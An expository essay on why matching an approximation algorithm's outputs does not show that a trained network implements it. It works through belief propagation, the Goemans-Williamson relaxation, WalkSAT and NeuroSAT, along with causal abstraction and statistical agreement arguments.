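# Why matching an approximation algorithm's outputs does not show that a network implements it

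## Approximation algorithms, the networks compared with them, and what "implements" means

An approximation algorithm is a fast procedure that returns a good but not always optimal answer to a hard optimization problem. People use them because many practical problems in scheduling, circuit layout, and hardware and software verification are NP-hard. No known method solves every instance of these problems exactly in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Strictly, the term covers only algorithms with a proven limit on how far their answers can fall from the optimum. It is also used more loosely to include heuristics without such a proof, and this looser use is more convenient for comparisons with neural networks.

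For about a decade researchers have also trained neural networks on these problems. Training adjusts a network's weights over many example instances and produces a procedure that no person wrote. That procedure often scores about as well as some classical algorithm. The score is poor evidence that the network has learned that algorithm, because good solvers of the same problem give similar answers on most instances, however they work inside. The network may sometimes have learned it, but judging this requires examining what the classical algorithm computes on the way to an answer and defining what it would mean for a network to compute the same thing.

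### Satisfiability, MaxSAT and Max-Cut

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true. Solvers usually take the formula as a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause is an "or" of literals, which are variables or their negations. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues, 2025) gives the example $(x_1 \lor \neg x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$. Setting $x_1$ and $x_3$ true and $x_2$ false satisfies it.

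MaxSAT is the problem of finding an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible, even when no assignment satisfies them all. *Understanding GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability through Approximation Algorithms* (Hůla, Mojžíšek and Janota, 2024) uses the example of the three clauses $x_1 \lor x_2$, $\neg x_1$ and $\neg x_2$. No assignment satisfies all three, but setting $x_1$ true and $x_2$ false satisfies two, so the optimum is two. MaxSAT is NP-hard even when every clause has only two literals.

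Max-Cut is the problem of splitting a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. In a ring of five vertices, alternating the groups works until the last edge, which joins two vertices of the same group because five is odd. The best cut therefore has four of the five edges. This ring is small enough to work through by hand, and the algorithms below behave differently on it.

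The usual measure of quality is the approximation ratio. A $\rho$-approximation algorithm runs in polynomial time and always returns a solution worth at least $\rho$ times the optimum, or, if it is randomized, does so on average. Assigning each vertex to a side by coin flip cuts half the edges on average, so it is a ½-approximation for Max-Cut. Nobody improved on that constant for nearly twenty years, until Goemans and Williamson raised it to 0.878 in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995). The ratio is a lower bound that holds even on the worst instance. In their experiments on random graphs, the algorithm usually found cuts worth at least 0.96 times the optimum, so 0.878 is the wrong benchmark for a network's average score.

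### Belief propagation

Belief propagation (BP) starts from a probability distribution over assignments and estimates, for each variable, how probable each of its values is. Mooij and Kappen, in *Sufficient conditions for convergence of the Sum-Product Algorithm*, write out the case where every variable is $+1$ or $-1$ and variables interact in pairs:

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_{\{i,j\}} J_{ij}\,x_i x_j + \sum_i \theta_i x_i\Big)$$

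The coupling $J_{ij}$ is positive if $x_i$ and $x_j$ tend to agree and negative if they tend to differ. The field $\theta_i$ biases a single variable toward one of its values, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting every field to zero and the coupling on every edge to $-\beta$ expresses Max-Cut. A larger $\beta$ puts more of the probability on the largest cuts.

BP keeps two numbers for every edge, one message in each direction. A round replaces all of them at once:

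$$\tanh \nu^{i\to j}_{\text{new}} = \tanh(J_{ij})\,\tanh\Big(\theta_i + \sum_{t \in \partial i \setminus j} \nu^{t\to i}\Big)$$

Here $\partial i$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. The sum leaves out $j$, the receiver, because otherwise $j$ would get its own message back as though it were fresh evidence. Once the messages settle, the belief about variable $i$ uses all of the incoming ones:

$$b_i(+1) = \tfrac12\Big[1 + \tanh\Big(\theta_i + \sum_{t\in\partial i}\nu^{t\to i}\Big)\Big]$$

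In a two-variable example of belief propagation with $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and $J_{12} = -0.5$, variable 1 is more likely to be $+1$ than $-1$, and variable 2 tends to differ from it. The message from 1 to 2 satisfies $\tanh\nu = \tanh(-0.5)\tanh(1) \approx -0.352$, so the belief that variable 2 is $+1$ is 0.324. Computing this probability directly from the four joint probabilities gives the same figure.

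That exactness holds on any tree. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) states that BP on a finite tree reaches its unique fixed point in at most as many rounds as the tree's diameter, the longest distance between two of its vertices. On graphs with loops, the messages may never converge, and even if they do, the beliefs may be inaccurate.

BP can also give correct beliefs that are useless for choosing a cut, as it does on the five-vertex ring with no fields. All-zero messages are a fixed point there. Mooij and Kappen prove that BP converges to a single fixed point whenever $(|\partial i| - 1)\tanh|J_{ij}|$ is below one at every vertex and edge, which is true for every $\beta$ in a ring because each vertex has two neighbours. So BP always ends with zero messages and a belief of exactly ½ at every vertex. This belief is correct because swapping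 the two groups gives an equally good cut.

The usual remedy is decimation, which fixes the variable with the most extreme belief, simplifies the problem and runs BP again. In the ring all beliefs tie, so any vertex can be fixed first. The other four vertices then form a path, which is a tree. As $\beta$ grows, the belief that a neighbour of the fixed vertex belongs in the opposite group approaches 0.8, because four of the five best cuts separate the two.

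For SAT, the messages pass between variables and clauses, and the rule has the same form but with longer sums. Survey propagation, a relative of BP, adds a third value, "undecided", to true and false. It does very well on random formulas close to the satisfiability threshold, the ratio of clauses to variables at which large random formulas stop being satisfiable.

### The Goemans-Williamson relaxation

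Write the group of vertex $i$ as $y_i = \pm1$. An edge then contributes $\frac12(1 - y_i y_j)$ to the cut, which is 1 if its ends lie in different groups and 0 otherwise. Goemans and Williamson replace each $y_i$ by a unit vector $v_i$ and each product by an inner product:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \tfrac12\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,(1 - v_i\cdot v_j)\qquad\text{subject to}\quad \|v_i\| = 1$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for an edge in an unweighted graph and 0 where there is no edge. Unlike the original problem, this one has efficient solvers, because it can be written as a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimization over the matrix of the vectors' inner products. Its optimum is at least as large as the value of the best cut, since every cut is a special case in which all the vectors lie along one line.

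To get back from vectors to groups, the algorithm draws a random direction $r$ and puts vertex $i$ in the first group if $v_i \cdot r \ge 0$. Geometrically, a random hyperplane through the origin slices the vectors into two sets. The chance that it separates two vectors at angle $\theta$ is $\theta/\pi$, while their edge adds $\frac12(1-\cos\theta)$ to the relaxed objective. The guarantee comes from the worst possible ratio of these two quantities:

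$$\alpha = \min_{0<\theta\le\pi}\ \frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{\theta}{1-\cos\theta} > 0.87856$$

The minimum occurs at an angle of about 134 degrees. Summing over the edges shows that the expected cut is at least $\alpha$ times the relaxed value, and therefore at least $\alpha$ times the best cut.

On the ring, the optimal vectors put neighbours 144 degrees apart and the relaxed value is about 4.52, against a true optimum of 4. The difference is the integrality gap. The hyperplane separates each pair of neighbours with probability 0.8, so the expected cut is exactly 4. Since no cut of the ring is larger than 4, rounding finds a best cut every time, even though the relaxed value is 13% above the optimum.

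The inequality holds for any unit vectors, optimal or not. If a network's vectors score well on the relaxed objective, random hyperplanes will therefore turn them into good cuts, however the network computed them. Rotating all the vectors together makes no difference to the algorithm, so any comparison of a network's vectors with a solver's must use their inner products or allow for a rotation.

And the relaxation is a problem to solve, which leaves the procedure open. Yau, Karalias and colleagues (2023), in *Are Graph Neural Networks Optimal Approximation Algorithms?*, solve it by projected gradient descent, where each vector steps away from the sum of its neighbours' vectors and then returns to unit length:

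$$v_i \leftarrow \text{normalize}\Big(v_i - \eta\sum_{j\in N(i)} v_j\Big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$. An interior-point solver would reach the same optimal value through quite different intermediate states, so someone who claims a network "does the SDP" hasn't said which steps it should take.

The same construction works for MaxSAT with two-literal clauses. One extra vector stands for "true", each variable takes its value from the sign of its inner product with that vector, and random-hyperplane rounding again guarantees a ratio of 0.878. The Unique Games Conjecture, an open hypothesis in complexity theory, gives a theoretical reason to expect SDPs to appear in learned solvers. If it is true, no polynomial-time algorithm has a better worst-case ratio than SDP-based ones for this whole family of problems.

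### WalkSAT

Local search keeps a complete assignment at all times and changes one variable per step. *Walksat in the 2004 SAT Competition*, by Kautz, Selman and McAllester, describes how WalkSAT does this. WalkSAT starts with a random assignment and repeatedly picks a random unsatisfied clause. For each variable in the clause, it computes the breakcount, which is the number of satisfied clauses that would become unsatisfied if that variable were flipped. If any variables have a breakcount of zero, it flips one of them. Otherwise, with a fixed probability $p$, it flips a random variable from the clause, and with probability $1 - p$, it flips the one with the lowest breakcount. For random formulas with three literals per clause, $p = 0.5$ usually works best.

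Take $(x_1 \lor \neg x_2) \land (x_2 \lor x_3)$ again and start from $x_1$ false, $x_2$ true, $x_3$ false. The first clause fails. Flipping $x_2$ would repair it but break the second clause, so $x_2$ has breakcount one. Flipping $x_1$ repairs it without breaking anything, so WalkSAT flips $x_1$, which satisfies the formula.

GSAT, an older relative, searches the whole formula for the best flip. WalkSAT considers only the variables in one random failed clause, because reaching any solution requires changing at least one of them. If clauses have at most $k$ literals, a random pick from the clause is right with probability at least $1/k$. For two-literal clauses, a pure random walk solves a satisfiable formula with high probability in about $n^2$ flips, where $n$ is the number of variables. For longer clauses, the only worst-case guarantees for such a walk are exponential, and WalkSAT's reputation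 comes from its performance in practice.

Between steps, WalkSAT stores only one bit per variable and counts derived from those bits. BP stores two real numbers per edge, and a gradient solver for the SDP stores a vector per variable. Checking whether a network implements one of these algorithms therefore means looking for something very different in each case.

### NeuroSAT

*Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, 2018) introduced NeuroSAT, a graph neural network (GNN). A GNN gives each node of a graph a vector and updates it from the vectors of the node's neighbours. NeuroSAT's graph has one node for every literal and one for every clause. One kind of edge joins each literal to the clauses that contain it, and another joins it to its negation. The small formula above becomes six literal nodes and two clause nodes.

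Every node holds a vector of 128 numbers. All literals start from one shared learned vector and all clauses from another, so at the outset nothing distinguishes one variable from the next except its place in the graph. A round consists of two updates:

$$C \leftarrow \mathbf{C_u}\big(C_h,\ M^{\top}\mathbf{L_{msg}}(L)\big), \qquad L \leftarrow \mathbf{L_u}\big(L_h,\ \text{Flip}(L),\ M\,\mathbf{C_{msg}}(C)\big)$$

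$L$ and $C$ are the literal and clause vectors, stacked into matrices, and $M$ records which literal occurs in which clause. The small networks $\mathbf{L_{msg}}$ and $\mathbf{C_{msg}}$ turn vectors into messages, and each node sums the messages it receives. Flip gives each literal the vector of its negation. $\mathbf{C_u}$ and $\mathbf{L_u}$ are LSTMs, recurrent units whose memories are $C_h$ and $L_h$. After the last round, another small network turns each literal's vector into a number, its "vote", and the average vote is the prediction. Every round uses the same weights, so the network can run for any number of rounds.

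NeuroSAT resembles BP partly by design. Selsam (2019), in *Neural Networks and the Satisfiability Problem*, names survey propagation and its relatives as an inspiration. But a NeuroSAT literal sends the same message to all of its clauses, whereas BP computes a separate message for each edge because each message leaves out what the receiver sent. NeuroSAT keeps vectors only on nodes, so it has no obvious place to store BP's full state.

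Selsam and colleagues generated the training formulas in pairs. They added random clauses to a formula until it became unsatisfiable, then negated one literal in the last clause, which made it satisfiable again. With 40 variables and almost 200 clauses, the two versions differ in one literal occurrence out of about a thousand, so the network can't use crude statistics to tell them apart. The formulas had 10 to 40 variables. The network ran for 26 rounds on each, and its only training signal was a single bit indicating whether the formula was satisfiable.

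On new 40-variable formulas, the trained network was right 85% of the time: 96% on unsatisfiable formulas and 73% on satisfiable ones. This difference is consistent with how the literals' votes change during a run. For some rounds, nearly every vote is weakly "unsatisfiable". On the satisfiable formulas that the network gets right, the votes then switch together to "satisfiable" within a few rounds and stay there. On the others, the votes remain weakly "unsatisfiable".

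Around the moment of the swing the literal vectors fall into two clusters, and the clusters encode an assignment. To read it, Selsam and colleagues find two cluster centres, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, with the standard k-means method. A variable $x_i$ goes to the first side if

$$\|x_i - \Delta_1\|^2 + \|\bar{x}_i - \Delta_2\|^2 < \|x_i - \Delta_2\|^2 + \|\bar{x}_i - \Delta_1\|^2$$

where $x_i$ and $\bar{x}_i$ stand for the vectors of the variable and its negation. The method doesn't reveal which side means "true", so they try both. One of the two candidates satisfied the formula in 70% of the satisfiable cases. Nobody had ever shown the network an assignment.

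Papers disagree about what the literal vectors do before the swing. Hůla and colleagues compare them to the vectors of an SDP relaxation being optimized, while *Concept Learning in the Wild* (2024) arrives at pseudo-code close to WalkSAT.

The name NeuroSAT now also refers to more than one trained network. Hůla and colleagues removed the message networks, cut the vectors from 128 numbers to 16 and still reached 85%. *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2026) keeps the original architecture but trains its supervised version on satisfying assignments from a SAT solver, which provide much more information than one bit. A finding about one of these networks may well not hold for another.

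### When a network implements an algorithm

A network implements an algorithm if its hidden states correspond to the algorithm's intermediate states and each network step changes them as the algorithm's step would. To make that exact, let $h$ be all the hidden vectors at some point of a run on instance $G$, and let $F_G$ be one round of the network. Let $A_G$ be one step of the candidate algorithm, the classical algorithm that someone proposes as the one the network implements. The claim is that there is a map $\tau$ from hidden states to algorithm states with

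$$\tau\big(F_G(h)\big) = A_G\big(\tau(h)\big)$$

Running the network for one round and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for one step. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects this idea to the philosopher David Chalmers's description of computations as automata whose states have many components, and grounds the correspondence in causal abstraction. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops the theory as a foundation for studying the internal workings of neural networks.

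The equation alone is too easy to satisfy. Suppose the hidden state preserves the formula and a count of the rounds so far. Then $\tau$ could ignore everything else, run WalkSAT on the formula for that many steps with some fixed list of random numbers, and report the result. The equation would hold on every ordinary run, even though the network contributed only the round count.

Causal abstraction rules this out by also comparing the effects of interventions. Under the definition in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), which goes back to Beckers and Halpern, $\tau$ must reach every state of the algorithm, and interventions on the algorithm must have the same effects as interventions on the network. The WalkSAT trick fails because its map reaches only the states along one run. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, also requires each quantity in the algorithm to come from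 its own, non-overlapping set of neurons. For a GNN, the natural counterpart is to read the state of variable $i$ from the vectors of its two literals, using the same rule for every variable, round and formula. Because the rule uses only those two vectors, it has little capacity to solve the formula itself.

*Parasite Features* (2026) describes the intervention as follows. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs, copies a chosen neuron's value from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. If the neuron holds one of the algorithm's quantities, the network's output should match the algorithm's output after the same swap.

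The definition has to allow some slack, because trained networks satisfy the equation approximately at best, and one round of the network might cover half a step of the algorithm or several steps. WalkSAT draws random numbers while a trained NeuroSAT is deterministic, so we can require only that the network's step be one that WalkSAT could have taken.

The weakest evidence for such a map is that the network and the algorithm give the same answers. On the five-vertex ring, BP with decimation, hyperplane rounding and plain local search always end with four edges cut, so a network that matches them there could not be evidence for one over the others. Disagreement is more useful. On a set of graph problems encoded as SAT, NeuroSAT solved 85% and survey propagation on its own solved none. Selsam and colleagues concluded from this that NeuroSAT had not simply found a way to approximate survey propagation.

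A better test is whether the network and the algorithm produce the same sequence of partial answers, obtained by rounding each one's state to an assignment after every step. Two procedures that reach the same solution by different routes will usually differ on this test. But rounding discards much of the state, so different states can give the same partial answer. For example, a BP variable with no field and incoming messages of 2, −1 and −0.5 has a belief of 0.73, because the messages sum to 0.5. Messages of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 give the same belief. In the next round, however, the message back to the first neighbour depends on the sum of the other two, which is −1.5 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, so the messages sent back have opposite signs.

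So the strongest match is in the algorithm's internal quantities: BP's messages, the inner products of the SDP vectors, and WalkSAT's current assignment and breakcounts. These determine what the algorithm does next, apart from WalkSAT's random draws, and "implements" is defined in terms of them.

### Readings of the architecture and readings of the weights

Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish generic from specific algorithmic readings of a network. A generic reading fits every setting of the weights, so it was already true before training and is easily mistaken for a finding about the trained network. Their examples include networks whose layers copy the iterations of a sparse-coding algorithm, which can be described as sparse coding whatever the training does. A specific reading depends on the trained weights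 and identifies the algorithm that this particular network runs. Ordinary training can move the weights to values with no clear relation to the algorithm that inspired the design, and Zhang and colleagues call this mismatch the "algorithmic alignment gap". To avoid it, they start from weights that carry out a known algorithm exactly and limit how far training may move them, as they did for a classifier of image textures.

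OptGNN, the network of Yau and colleagues, makes the gap easy to see. For Max-Cut its layer is

$$v_i \leftarrow \text{normalize}\Big(M_t\begin{bmatrix} v_i\\ \sum_{j\in N(i)} v_j\end{bmatrix}\Big)$$

with a learned matrix $M_t$. If $M_t$ keeps the first block as it is and multiplies the second by $-\eta$, the layer is exactly the gradient step for the SDP. Change that one sign and the same layer pulls neighbouring vectors together, which is the way to a very bad cut. The description "passes vectors along edges and rescales them, as an SDP solver does" fits both. Yau and colleagues prove that, with enough layers, some setting of the weights comes as close as one likes to the SDP optimum, for Max-Cut and for a wide class of related problems. The theorem concerns what the architecture can express. Which setting a given training run finds is a separate matter.

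NeuroSAT's architecture has produced two different procedures. Selsam and colleagues trained it a second time on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small built-in contradictions. This network, NeuroUNSAT, reached 100% accuracy, and as far as they could tell it did so by recognizing the three patterns. Unlike NeuroSAT, it did not search for assignments. Both networks used the same graph, two updates and vote. A claim that NeuroSAT implements BP, an SDP solver or WalkSAT is therefore about one set of trained weights, and the architecture's message passing and vector at every node do not support it.

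## How much agreement to expect from two good solvers that work differently

The easiest way to test whether a trained network implements a candidate algorithm is to run both on the same instances and count how often their answers match. The count is usually high, but it would usually be high even if the network worked differently. Two solvers that are nearly always right can rarely disagree, so their accuracies alone determine most of their agreement.

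### The range that accuracy allows

Suppose the instances are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a formula is satisfiable, and two solvers are right on shares $a$ and $b$ of them. Let $x$ be the share that both get right. Then only the first solver is right on $a - x$, only the second on $b - x$, and both are wrong on the remaining $1 - a - b + x$. With two possible answers, two wrong solvers give the same wrong answer. They therefore agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

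$$\text{agreement} = x + (1 - a - b + x) = 1 - a - b + 2x$$

The share that both get wrong can't be negative, so $x$ is at least $a + b - 1$. Nor can $x$ exceed the smaller of $a$ and $b$. For any two solvers with $a + b \ge 1$, this gives

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{agreement} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

If the two solvers err independently of each other, $x = ab$ and the agreement is $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$.

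| Accuracies | Least possible agreement | With independent errors | Most possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 85% | 70% | 74.5% | 100% |
| 85% and 95% | 80% | 81.5% | 90% |
| 95% and 95% | 90% | 90.5% | 100% |
| 99% and 99% | 98% | 98.02% | 100% |

If a network and BP are each 95% accurate and agree on 91% of instances, they agree almost exactly as often as two unrelated solvers would. If each is 99% accurate, they can differ on at most 20 formulas in a test set of 1,000. The comparison therefore becomes less informative as the network improves. NeuroSAT, at 85% accuracy, could disagree with an equally accurate solver on many formulas, and a better successor could disagree on fewer.

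Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, use the same formula for independent errors to compare image classifiers with people. They also show that if independent errors would give agreement $c$ of at least one half, the observed agreement must be at least $\sqrt{2c - 1}$. For two solvers that are each 95% accurate, $c$ is 0.905 and the bound is 0.9, as in the table.

If two solvers are each 95% accurate and their errors are independent, their agreement is near the bottom of the possible range, because both fail on only about one instance in 400. Most real pairs will agree more than this, if only because some instances are hard for every solver. Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that independent errors give zero, which corrects for accuracy but not for this shared difficulty.

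### What one more instance adds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the network's answer on a test instance supports the hypothesis that it implements algorithm A over the hypothesis that it implements algorithm B. The ratio is the probability of that answer under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second, so a ratio above one favours A. The ratios for separate instances can be multiplied if the network's deviations from its algorithm are independent across instances.

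Trained networks are imperfect copies at best, so suppose the network returns its algorithm's answer with probability $1 - \varepsilon$ and the other answer with probability $\varepsilon$. When A and B give the same answer on an instance, the likelihood ratio between the network implementing A and implementing B is $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-\varepsilon) = 1$ if the network gives that answer too, and $\varepsilon/\varepsilon = 1$ if it gives the opposite answer. The instance therefore doesn't favor either algorithm, whether or not their shared answer is correct.

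Where A and B disagree, the likelihood ratio is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ in favour of whichever the network follows. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ that is 19. If the network follows A on three such instances, the combined ratio is 6,859, whereas ten thousand easy formulas that both algorithms solve give a combined ratio of one. For the same reason, NeuroSAT's success on graph problems that survey propagation could not solve was strong evidence against the idea that it approximates survey propagation.

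A large set of easy instances can still provide strong evidence against a less accurate rival. Suppose the rival procedure solves each easy instance with probability 0.99, the candidate algorithm solves all of them, and the network solves 1,000 in a row. The rival would do that with probability $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004, so the result favors the candidate by roughly 23,000 to one. But the test only measures accuracy, so it can't distinguish the candidate from any other algorithm that solves all 1,000 instances. The most important rival in practice is some good procedure that nobody has written down, which could be as accurate as the network. Easy instances again provide almost no evidence against that rival.

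### Equal scores, equal values and equal assignments

For optimization problems, "the network matches the algorithm" can mean several things. The loosest is that their average scores are equal. If one Max-Cut solver reaches 96% of the optimum on every graph, and another reaches 100% on half of the graphs and 92% on the rest, their averages are equal, but they find cuts of different sizes on every graph.

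Requiring two solvers to reach the same objective value on each instance is stricter, but it still permits different answers. The five-vertex ring has five best cuts, each leaving a different edge uncut. If two solvers each pick one of these five at random, their values always match, but they return the same cut only one time in five.

The strictest of these requirements is that both solvers assign the same value to every variable (for Max-Cut, up to swapping the two groups). An assignment to 40 variables can convey up to 40 bits of information, compared with at most one for a yes-or-no answer. How much it conveys depends on the instance. When a formula has only one satisfying assignment, any two solvers that satisfy it must return that assignment, so the match adds no information beyond the fact that both succeeded.

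This requirement can also be too strict. Hyperplane rounding on the ring leaves each of the five edges uncut with probability one fifth, so two runs of the Goemans-Williamson algorithm return different cuts 80% of the time. A mismatch between the network's cut and the cut from a single run therefore can't rule out the algorithm. For a randomized candidate, the fair comparison is how often the algorithm would produce the network's assignment over many runs.

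Even when networks return probabilities or other continuous quantities, comparing the numbers directly can miss differences. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) gives an example from linear regression. The task is to learn two coefficients, $w_1$ and $w_2$, from one observation in which both inputs are 1 and the output is 1. This shows little more than that the coefficients add up to about one. A Gaussian prior and a spike-and-slab prior, which gives extra weight to coefficients being zero, lead to beliefs with the same mean, $(0.5, 0.5)$, but quite different shapes.

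For a new input of $(1, -1)$, the mean prediction is zero under both priors, but the predictive distribution has one peak under the Gaussian prior and two under the spike-and-slab prior. Comparing only the mean predictions would therefore show a perfect match between two procedures whose predictive distributions differ.

Aswadi and colleagues avoid this problem by having the network continue a sequence many times and calculating what each continuation implies about the hidden quantity. In a coin-flipping task, after 5 ones and 27 zeros, the shares of ones in the completed sequences closely match the exact distribution given by Bayes' rule. This method recovers much more of the network's implicit distribution over the hidden quantity from outputs alone, but it can't show the steps the network used to reach it.

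### Problems on which every exact method gives the same answer

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the rule that maps inputs to outputs from the algorithm that carries it out. In their example, Quicksort and Mergesort compare and move items in different ways but always return the same list, so the output can't show which algorithm produced it.

The same situation arises even with a very small function. "Exclusive or" is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and a test can cover all four combinations of inputs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted 56 formulas for it that use AND, OR and negation to a depth of at most three. One way to compute it is "$x$ or $y$, and not both", and another is "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$". When both inputs are true, the two parts of the first formula, "$x$ or $y$" and "both", are true, and the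 two parts of the second are false. The intermediate values differ even though the final answer is the same for every combination of inputs.

Belief propagation on a tree has exactly this problem. Consider the earlier example with two variables, $\theta_1 = 1$, $\theta_2 = 0$ and $J_{12} = -0.5$, where BP gave 0.324 as the probability that variable 2 is $+1$. Brute-force enumeration lists the four joint states and their weights:

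$$e^{0.5} \approx 1.649,\quad e^{1.5} \approx 4.482,\quad e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607,\quad e^{-1.5} \approx 0.223$$

Variable 2 is $+1$ in the first and third states. Their sum, 2.255, divided by the total, 6.960, is 0.324. A third method, variable elimination, removes one variable at a time by summing over its values. Here it sums out variable 1, which leaves 2.255 for $+1$ and 4.705 for $-1$. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.324 again.

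The three methods' internal computations differ more as trees grow. With 20 two-valued variables, enumeration goes through 1,048,576 joint states. BP computes 38 messages, two for each of the 19 edges, and uses them to get the beliefs for all the variables. Variable elimination builds 19 small tables in sequence to get the probabilities for one variable, and may need a new sequence for another. All three methods return identical probabilities on every tree, so the likelihood ratio between any two methods is one on every instance, hard or easy.

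This makes problems that BP solves exactly, such as those on trees, the worst place to test for BP. They are attractive because the correct answer is known, and a close match does show that the network computes the right probabilities, which a crude shortcut wouldn't. But BP's characteristic mistakes appear only on graphs with loops, where its answers differ from those of exact methods.

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually careful test of this kind. Garnier-Brun and colleagues generated sequences of 16 symbols from a branching tree, hid one symbol and trained a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict it. The predicted probabilities came close to those of belief propagation (BP).

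They then changed the test data, removing some of the long-range correlations without retraining the network. BP run with the original assumptions, which are now incorrect, is no longer the best predictor on such data, yet the network's accuracy still matched it. This is good evidence about which model of the data the network had learned, and it rules out a network that adapts to the new correlations. But it isn't evidence for BP over variable elimination, because variable elimination with the same assumptions would give the same incorrect probabilities.

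Garnier-Brun and colleagues regard the match as evidence that the network's computation is equivalent to BP, but their own analysis includes a second message-passing procedure with the same outputs. BP takes eight steps on their tree, which has four levels of branching: four steps up and four down. The transformer had only four layers, so textbook BP doesn't fit into it at one step per layer. To show that four layers could be enough, they constructed "a different recursion with the same result", which uses more memory and computes the downward messages while still moving up the tree. They say this construction isn't an exact explanation of what the trained network does.

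Networks that work very differently inside can also reach the same exact answers. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained several networks to guess outputs under a hidden rule that pairs 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one to one. After some pairs have appeared, the correct belief about the next output is uniform over the outputs not yet seen, so with four left the uncertainty is exactly two bits.

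A transformer missed the correct uncertainty by 0.007 bits on average, an LSTM by 0.009 and Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent network, by 0.010. The transformer can look back at every earlier pair, while the LSTM has to keep any information about those pairs in a state of fixed size. The two almost certainly don't store the same things in the same way, but their scores on this task don't show that difference.

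The networks differed more on a second task, in which a hidden state moves at random along a chain and emits a symbol at each step. The forward algorithm, which is BP passing messages in one direction along the chain, gives the exact belief. The LSTM now missed it by 0.411 bits, compared with 0.049 for the transformer and 0.024 for Mamba.

An even closer match failed on longer sequences. Agarwal and colleagues removed attention from the top two layers of a transformer. On sequences of 20 steps, the training length, this variant was within 0.0016 bits of the exact uncertainty, and either it or the full transformer could have been mistaken for the forward algorithm. On sequences of 50 steps, the variant was off by 1.79 bits, when the largest possible uncertainty with five symbols is 2.32 bits. The full transformer was off by 0.029 bits.

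Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the full transformer had learned a rule that works at any position, because its accuracy fell only gradually on the longer sequences. This is plausible, since a fixed-length shortcut and a true recursion would give different predictions on those sequences. They also rightly describe their central claim as one about the input-output function, since that is what matching a posterior can show.

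### Can exact answers force the weights?

Exact answers would show that a network runs belief propagation (BP) if it had no other way to produce them. Suppose a small, ordinary transformer is trained on random graphs, each with two yes-or-no variables and one factor, a table of four numbers that weights their joint values. Its outputs end up within 0.00075 of the exact probabilities on average. Someone who takes this as confirmation of BP might cite a theorem that a transformer with exact posteriors must have BP's weights.

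For one kind of transformer the theorem is true, and its main step is short. Let a unit receive two independent beliefs, $m_0$ and $m_1$, that the same variable is true. BP combines them into a single belief $q$ by adding their logits:

$$\operatorname{logit} q = \operatorname{logit} m_0 + \operatorname{logit} m_1$$

The logit of a probability $m$ is $\ln\frac{m}{1-m}$, its log-odds, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ turns log-odds back into a probability. Now assume that the unit has the form

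$$\sigma\big(w_0 \operatorname{logit} m_0 + w_1 \operatorname{logit} m_1 + b\big)$$

and that its output is exact for all inputs. Setting both beliefs to ½ makes both logits zero, and the correct output is ½, so $b = 0$. Keeping $m_1$ at ½ and varying $m_0$, the correct output is $m_0$ itself, so $w_0 = 1$. By symmetry $w_1 = 1$. A similar argument applies to attention if its only job is to fetch the beliefs of the right neighbours.

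The assumed form almost entirely determines the result. A unit that adds log-odds with adjustable coefficients and applies a sigmoid is already BP's update with three numbers left open. Requiring exactness fixes those numbers, but it couldn't have selected a different procedure because the assumed form allows no other.

If the network is more flexible, the method is no longer unique. With $m_0 = 0.8$ and $m_1 = 0.4$, a network could add the log-odds, about 1.386 and −0.405, to get 0.981, then apply the sigmoid to get 0.727. It could instead multiply the beliefs to get 0.32, multiply their complements to get 0.12, and divide 0.32 by their sum, 0.44, which also gives 0.727. Or it could store a fine grid of answers and interpolate. With enough units, ordinary feed-forward layers can approximate any of these methods on a bounded range of inputs.

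The small transformer is outside the theorem for other reasons too. Ordinary transformers usually have ReLU or similar units between their layers, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, isn't a sigmoid of added log-odds. This invalidates the inference, because the weights of a network with a different form don't correspond to BP's coefficients, even approximately. The theorem also assumes exact answers for every input, while the experiment measures a small average error on a sample. This gap is less serious, because if the network did have the assumed form, a small enough error over a wide range of inputs would still determine the coefficients approximately.

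The test graph is also too small for the question to mean much. If the factor gives weights 0.9 and 0.3 to the joint states in which the first variable is false, and 0.2 and 0.6 to those in which it is true, the probability that it is true is $(0.2 + 0.6)/2.0 = 0.4$. BP and enumeration both compute that sum, and BP does so in a single round. The candidate algorithms therefore barely differ in their steps, and there is no second round in which a difference could develop.

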